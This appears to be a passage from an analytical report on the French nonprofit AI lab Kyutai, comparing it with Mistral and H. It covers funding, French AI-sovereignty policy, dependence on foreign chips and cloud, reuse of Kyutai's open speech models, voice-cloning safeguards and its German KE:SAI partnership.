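|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit endowment fund | Private company | Private company |
| Money raised | Nearly €300 million pledged in 2023 | €3 billion in September 2026, after €1.7 billion in 2025 and earlier rounds | $220 million in its first round, 2024 |
| Owners | No shareholders; the founding donors may keep control | Founders and investors, including ASML, Nvidia and Bpifrance | Founders and investors, including Accel, Amazon and Bpifrance |
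| Main product | Research, mostly on speech | Language models, an assistant and computing | Agents that operate software |
| Released openly | Papers, code and weights; no promise to release training data | Weights of some models | Weights of both Holo4 models and several earlier ones |
| Relation to the state | No recorded grant | Bpifrance is a shareholder; France 2030 has supported a project | Bpifrance invested in the first round |

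Open weights no longer set Kyutai apart, since H has also released the weights of its newest models. But Kyutai has also promised to release its code and technical details, and it has no shareholders expecting a return on its models. If it runs short of money, it has to find another donor or earn the money through Kyutai Transfer, whereas Mistral and H can go back to their investors.

### What the three share

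Kyutai, Mistral and H depend more on the same people than on each other. Niel and Schmidt have funded all three. Their founding researchers came largely from Meta and DeepMind, so American companies paid for much of the experience these French organisations now use. Capacity reported iliad's statement that Mistral and H both use Scaleway's computing, though only Kyutai is known to get it at cost.

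If Niel withdrew his support, Kyutai would suffer much more than Mistral or H. Kyutai gets perhaps a third of its money, as well as the chips it runs on, from his group, while Mistral has many large shareholders and can afford its own computing. The technical links are weaker than the financial ones. H built Holo3 on a Chinese model, although Niel had backed two French organisations that build language models.

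### Complement, training ground or source of spin-offs?

Kyutai's researchers have described their work as a complement to what the companies do. Alexandre Défossez said at the launch that Kyutai did not aim to go as fast as Mistral, because its ambition was to provide "a scientific purpose, an understanding and a code base", according to The Decoder. H's history gives this view some support. H had $220 million and a team of experienced scientists, and within about a year it was organising itself around a few large customers. If Cloix is right about why the founders left, H, which had investors to satisfy, struggled to keep people who wanted to do theoretical research. Kyutai can offer them a place to do it. But Cloix was explaining departures that happened before he took over, and he had reason to present his own plan as the practical one.

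Kyutai is arguably also a training ground. At its launch, it promised to take on master's students as interns and to supervise doctoral students and postdocs (Kyutai, 2023), and Défossez expects training to be its most lasting contribution. So far, though, the best-documented moves are by senior researchers who joined Kyutai from American companies. This argument depends heavily on whether Kyutai's own students go on to Mistral, H or an American laboratory, which will take some years to find out.

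The evidence for spin-offs is more concrete, since Gradium came directly out of Kyutai. FirstMark Capital and Eurazeo, which had also invested in H, led Gradium's funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Eric Schmidt, Xavier Niel Back French AI Voice Startup Gradium* (2025). Kyutai Transfer can now create other spin-offs or take stakes in them. This arrangement benefits the donors, who funded open research as philanthropists and then bought shares in a company built by people who had done that research. Other investors could read the same papers, but the donors had also been in touch with the team for two years.

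Kyutai has produced only one spin-off in three years, too few to suggest that it exists mainly to create start-ups, and it still publishes free research. For now, it seems to complement the companies, though it has begun to create its own. Each new spin-off could take away some of the few researchers who do the open work.

### Mensch's charge against the American laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic have called for regulation of AI. In June 2026 Mensch accused his American competitors of "fear marketing" intended to entrench monopolies, as Franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026) reported. In his view they want rules that would stop other companies from catching up. Rules do often favour large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests over more sales.

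Supporters of regulation reply that many people who give these warnings have no model to sell. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Lawmakers can also spare small companies. The EU's AI Act, for instance, reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for the most capable ones. Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument too, and Mistral, worth more than €21 billion, is no longer a small newcomer. More importantly, a laboratory can profit from a true warning, so the fact that OpenAI would gain from regulation is little evidence of how dangerous its models are.

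Kyutai's backers have taken positions on regulation close to Mensch's. At the 2023 conference where they presented the laboratory, Niel argued that regulation could make it harder for European newcomers to catch up. Schmidt said there that France would win if "Brussels is kept under some level of control". Macron, who appeared by video, wanted the EU to regulate the uses of AI rather than the companies that make models.

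The scientists who run Kyutai appear to have taken no public position on severe AI risks, and they may not share the views of their donors or of Mensch. Their commitment to open science affects safety, because nobody can recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them. The most obvious danger from Kyutai's small speech models is impersonation, since software that can copy a speaker's voice for translation could also help a fraudster.

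## Does Kyutai make France less dependent on others for AI?

Kyutai makes France less dependent on others for speech technology but has so far made little difference in other areas of AI. French politicians usually use "AI sovereignty" in a broader sense, to mean that ministries, companies and the intelligence services can keep working if a foreign government cuts off a supplier. The United States provided an example of such a cutoff in June 2026.

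### The June 2026 plan

In mid-June the US administration ordered Anthropic to reserve its most advanced models for US citizens. Xavier Albertini, a centre-right deputy, told the government that tools used across Europe had stopped working overnight, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*. The economy minister, Roland Lescure, identified the model as Mythos and called the decision a thunderclap. He thought it would backfire because Anthropic employs many foreigners, and he expected Washington to adjust it within days.

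On 16 June, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million for AI through France 2030. He said France could not depend on "the goodwill of certain partners" who could cut off access, as quoted in Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026). The money is for computing, research, companies and industry. The plan also includes a health assistant on the public insurer's website by the end of the year and a platform for public data, according to Xinhua's *La France va doter ses agents publics d'un outil d'IA "souverain" (PM)* (2026).

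Lescure told the deputies that the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, would replace the American company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision. The case for sovereignty is strong here, since an intelligence service has to keep secrets even from allies.

The most visible item was a single "sovereign" assistant for state employees, meaning that France controls how the tool is built and hosted (Stanciuc, 2026, *France to spend €655m on AI and a single chatbot*). About 10,000 people in six ministries had tried it for ten months. The government then launched it for about a million employees, according to Boursorama's *Fonction publique* (2026). Maddyness puts the total state workforce at 2.6 million. The state also barred its staff from using tools such as ChatGPT and required them to use a French model (Imperatrice, 2026, *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*).

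A month later, Valentin still described the deployment as planned for the end of 2026, so the June launch was probably the start of a gradual rollout. He complained that the government had not disclosed where it would host the assistant. It is unclear how many people use it in late 2026. In *L’État a choisi une IA répondant mal aux besoins des agents*, Carbon (2026) argued that it serves civil servants poorly. If he is right, some will go back to ChatGPT on their own phones, and the ban will be hard to enforce.

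The government has continued in the same direction. On 10 September, two ministers signed a pact with French software companies to speed up the state's use of sovereign products, according to numerique.gouv.fr's *Pacte Numérique et IA*. Kyutai appears to have no part in these efforts. Its models mostly generate and transcribe speech, but office workers need help with reading and drafting, so a ministry that lost access to Mythos could not replace it with Moshi.

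### Kyutai's dependence, layer by layer

A laboratory can be French in some respects and foreign in others. When Emmanuel Marcovitch of the Court of Accounts described the state's own computer systems to a parliamentary inquiry in March 2026, he separated hardware, software and data (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 4*, 2026). Describing an AI laboratory requires more detailed categories.

| Layer | Kyutai | Mistral AI |
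|---|---|---|
| Chips | Neither French nor European: Nvidia | Neither: Nvidia |
| Cloud | French: Scaleway | French, at least in part: Scaleway and its own machines |
| Money | Mostly French, with one American founding donor | French, European and American |
| Researchers | French-trained, with experience at American companies | Much the same among the founders |
| Models | French, made with some American tools | French, made with some American tools |
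| Users | Worldwide, with few known in France | French and international |

Marcovitch told the inquiry that neither France nor Europe has sovereignty in hardware. Kyutai also depends on American chips. It trained Moshi on 1,016 Nvidia H100 chips, according to its *Model Card for Moshi*. If the US government banned further sales, Kyutai could keep using the chips Scaleway already owns, but it would fall behind laboratories with newer ones.

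Small models reduce this dependence for the people who use them. Kyutai's text-to-speech model Pocket TTS, released in January 2026, has 100 million parameters, about a seventieth the size of Moshi's text model. It runs about six times faster than real time on two processor cores of a MacBook Air, according to Kyutai's *Pocket TTS*. The laptop is still American, but a French company could run the model on almost any computer it already has.

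The cloud layer is the most clearly French. Three American companies hold about 70% of the European cloud market, according to Valentin. Marcovitch pointed to the Cloud Act, a 2018 law that lets American judges demand data from providers in the United States even when the data is stored abroad. Kyutai publishes most of its work and has few secrets, so its main benefit from using a French supplier is that the American government cannot easily order that supplier to close its account. Kyutai distributes its models through Hugging Face, an American company with French founders, but if the site removed them, other people would still have their copies.

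Eric Schmidt could refuse to give Kyutai more money, but he can't take back the models it has already published. The laboratory depends far more on Xavier Niel, who is French.

The research team is French for as long as its members stay, but American companies could lure them away.

Kyutai's models are more French than many, since it trained even Moshi's text model itself. But it used OpenAI's Whisper to transcribe seven million hours of audio for Moshi, and Microsoft's WavLM to train the codec. Common Crawl, an American nonprofit's archive of the web, supplied 87.5% of the training text. All three were free to download, so Kyutai's independence depends partly on Americans sharing their models and data.

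Adoption is the weakest part of Kyutai's contribution to France's AI independence. When Journal du Net asked Alexandre Défossez in June 2026 which products used Kyutai's models, the only French one he named was the *La Provence* voice, a project with CMA CGM, a Kyutai donor. He said Kyutai was also discussing applications with iliad but had nothing to announce.

No layer of Kyutai drew on several European countries before its German partnership in 2026. Mistral is more European in this sense, because the Dutch company ASML led its 2025 funding round. ASML and Bpifrance are both shareholders, so Valentin's July 2026 claim that Mistral's main investors are non-European is too sweeping. Nvidia and other American investors also hold stakes, so non-Europeans might hold more in total, but confirming this would require the size of each stake. Mistral's September funding round may also have changed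 the balance since he wrote.

A shareholder's nationality also matters less than who can stop the service. An American investor with a minority stake can't switch off Mistral's models, but an American ban on chip sales would hurt both Mistral and Kyutai.

### What openness gives France

Marcovitch gave the inquiry an example of what dependence costs. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware, whose software lets one server do the work of several, licence prices rose as much as sevenfold for some customers. The agency that runs the French state's financial software paid 35% more.

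A ministry with a copy of an open model avoids this risk. It can run the model on its own machines and adapt it to its vocabulary, and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the copy. If the tools that stopped working in June had been open models on French servers, they would have kept running. The ministry can also inspect the weights and code, but it can't fully check what the model learned without the training data. It still has to pay for machines and people who know how to use them.

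The usual objection is that foreign rivals can download the same files. To show Kyutai's influence, Défossez named three companies that had reused its work. Their papers show that they took different things from it.

**Nvidia built directly on Kyutai's model.** In *PersonaPlex*, Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026) started with Moshi's weights, kept its design and trained it on about 2,250 hours of artificial conversations. The training took six hours on eight chips. Users can give the new version a role in writing and a voice with a short recording. When GPT-4o graded answers to customer service questions, it averaged 4.48, compared with 1.75 for Moshi and 4.73 for Google's Gemini. Nvidia therefore got a much better product out of Kyutai's work with a tiny fraction of the computing used to train Moshi.

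**Alibaba used part of Kyutai's design.** Défossez said that Qwen's speech synthesis reuses Kyutai's text-to-speech model. *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) credits only the way Kyutai's codec, Mimi, separates the content of speech from the detail of its sound. One of Alibaba's two codecs follows Mimi closely, with the same 12.5 frames a second and lists of 2,048 codes, and it also learns from WavLM. Alibaba appears to have trained this codec itself, and the language model is its own. In Alibaba's tests, the new codec preserved a speaker's voice better than Mimi, with a similarity score of 0.95 against 0.87.

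Mistral's *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) describes a model that transcribes speech as it arrives, using a method from Kyutai called delayed streams modelling. The model processes sound and text in parallel, with the text a fixed delay behind. Every 80 milliseconds it outputs either a piece of text or a blank, and it learns to output blanks until it has received enough audio. Mistral trained the part that processes audio from scratch and took the part that generates text from its own Ministral 3B. With a delay of about half a second, the model got 8.5% of words wrong on short English recordings, against 12.3% for a Kyutai model about a quarter of its size. It handles 13 languages, compared with two, English and French, for Kyutai's.

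Défossez is right that Nvidia, Alibaba and Mistral all built on Kyutai's work, though only Nvidia clearly reused the weights. Keeping the weights private would have stopped Nvidia from doing so, but Alibaba and Mistral could still have learned what they needed from published papers.

Giving the United States and China the same tools defeats the purpose if France wants a lead over them, but not if it wants to avoid being cut off. A French hospital's copy of a speech model works just as well after Nvidia has downloaded one. AI sovereignty is about not being cut off, so the objection is weaker than it looks. It is strongest in Nvidia's case, because Kyutai helped the company on which French AI depends most. But Nvidia released PersonaPlex's weights too, so French developers can build on its improvements.

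### Is influence a form of independence?

Supporters of openness can also reply that France gains when others adopt its designs. Alibaba's and Mistral's codecs both work at 12.5 frames a second, like Mimi. People who shape a widely used design understand it early, and others want to collaborate with them. Défossez told Journal du Net that companies had come to Kyutai wanting to build on its models, though he could not name them.

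This influence is worth having, but it does not make France independent. A standard gives its owner power if the owner can charge for it or deny others its use. Kyutai files no patents, and Moshi's licence requires only credit. Its users can also switch to other methods. Six months after Alibaba's first speech synthesis report, *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) kept the 12.5 frames a second but replaced the several codes in each frame with one code from a list of 59,049. Mistral tried Moshi's way of filling in the fine detail of the sound when it built its own speech synthesiser, but preferred another, according to *Voxtral TTS* (2026).

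The better argument that Kyutai makes France less dependent is that France has a team that can build a speech model from scratch and explain every step to others. Those skills would be useful in a crisis even if no foreign company had ever copied Mimi.

### Voice imitation

Openness also makes voice imitation harder to control. Kyutai took this seriously enough to test several safeguards.

For Moshi, Kyutai relied mainly on training the model to speak in a single voice. Défossez and colleagues generated 100 hours of conversation between Moshi and an artificial speaker to see whether Moshi would drift into the other voice. In 98.7% of the segments, Moshi sounded more like itself than like the other speaker. They also checked whether Moshi would repeat recordings from its training data. When given the first three seconds of the recording that appeared most often in the data, an early version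 continued it exactly in at least 98% of attempts. After the team removed duplicates from the data, this never happened in 100,000 attempts. On a test for harmful text, Moshi ranked in the middle of the models compared, with a safety score of 83 against 99 for GPT-4.

The team then tried watermarking, which hides an inaudible signal in the sound so that software can recognise it as artificial. An existing watermark, AudioSeal, worked almost perfectly on untouched audio. But compressing the audio with Mimi, Kyutai's own codec, and then restoring it erased the signal, so the detector could no longer tell marked speech from unmarked.

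Another approach puts the watermark into the model's choice of codes. To find it, the detector must turn the sound back into the same codes, and Mimi often produced different ones. The first code in a frame was unchanged 77% of the time and the last only 30%. Défossez and colleagues called this a negative result.

Other researchers have since made progress in watermarking Moshi's speech, and they could test their ideas on the model because it was open. *Hidden in Plain Tokens* (2026) describes a watermark that a detector can find with very few false alarms, and *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) develops another. But a fraudster who runs an open model can turn the watermark off, which Kyutai gives as one of its reasons for leaving watermarks out of its speech synthesisers.

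In July 2025 Kyutai published a speech synthesiser with hundreds of ready-made voices but held back the part that copies new ones, "to prevent abuse" (Kyutai (2025)). It did release a weaker model that can copy voices, with a similarity score of 74.9%, compared with 80.9% for the main model. Kyutai judged releasing it safe because other available models were about as good.

Kyutai has since relaxed the policy. Pocket TTS can copy the voice in any recording when people run it on their own computers, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*. Users must log in and accept conditions to download the weights, but OpenEnsemble's *pocket-tts* offers a copy of the English version without that step. PersonaPlex similarly removed Moshi's limit of one voice, because Nvidia briefly trained the model to imitate others.

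These safeguards slowed misuse of Kyutai's models but did not prevent it. The extra danger is probably small, because fraudsters have alternatives. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, released in the same month as Pocket TTS, copies a voice from three seconds of audio, and anyone can use it commercially. But every laboratory can point to what others have released, so this would be a poor reason to release something much more dangerous, such as a model that can break into computer networks. For small speech models, the benefits of open release seem to outweigh the added harm.

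### KE:SAI

On 20 May 2026 Kyutai and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German centre for basic AI research, opened a joint nonprofit laboratory called KE:SAI (Kyutai ELLIS Scalable Autonomous Intelligence), with offices in Paris and Tübingen. It works on physical AI, meaning systems that understand and act in the real world, such as robots and self-driving cars. According to Cyber Valley's *Kyutai and ELLIS Tübingen launch KE:SAI* (2026), the laboratory will offer a "fully open technology stack", computing power and workshops for building prototypes.

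The partnership makes Kyutai's researchers and funding more European, and Kyutai chose to put its new laboratory partly outside France. The ELLIS Institute brings links to the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The institute gets funding from a private foundation and public money from the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Cem Özdemir, who heads the state's government, welcomed the laboratory as a step towards "Europe's digital sovereignty", though politicians tend to say such things at openings.

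Physical AI is a sensible subject for Europe, which has large car and machinery makers that could use the results. Kyutai's speech models have few obvious industrial customers in France. KE:SAI argues that open sharing sped up other areas of AI but has not yet done so for physical AI.

The objection about rivals is stronger for driving than for speech. Chinese and American carmakers compete directly with German and French ones, and they could download an open driving model the day it was released. European manufacturers would gain an advantage only if they worked closely with the laboratory and put its research into their vehicles before their rivals did. They would at least have a model that no foreign supplier could withdraw, but they would still have to buy the chips to run it.
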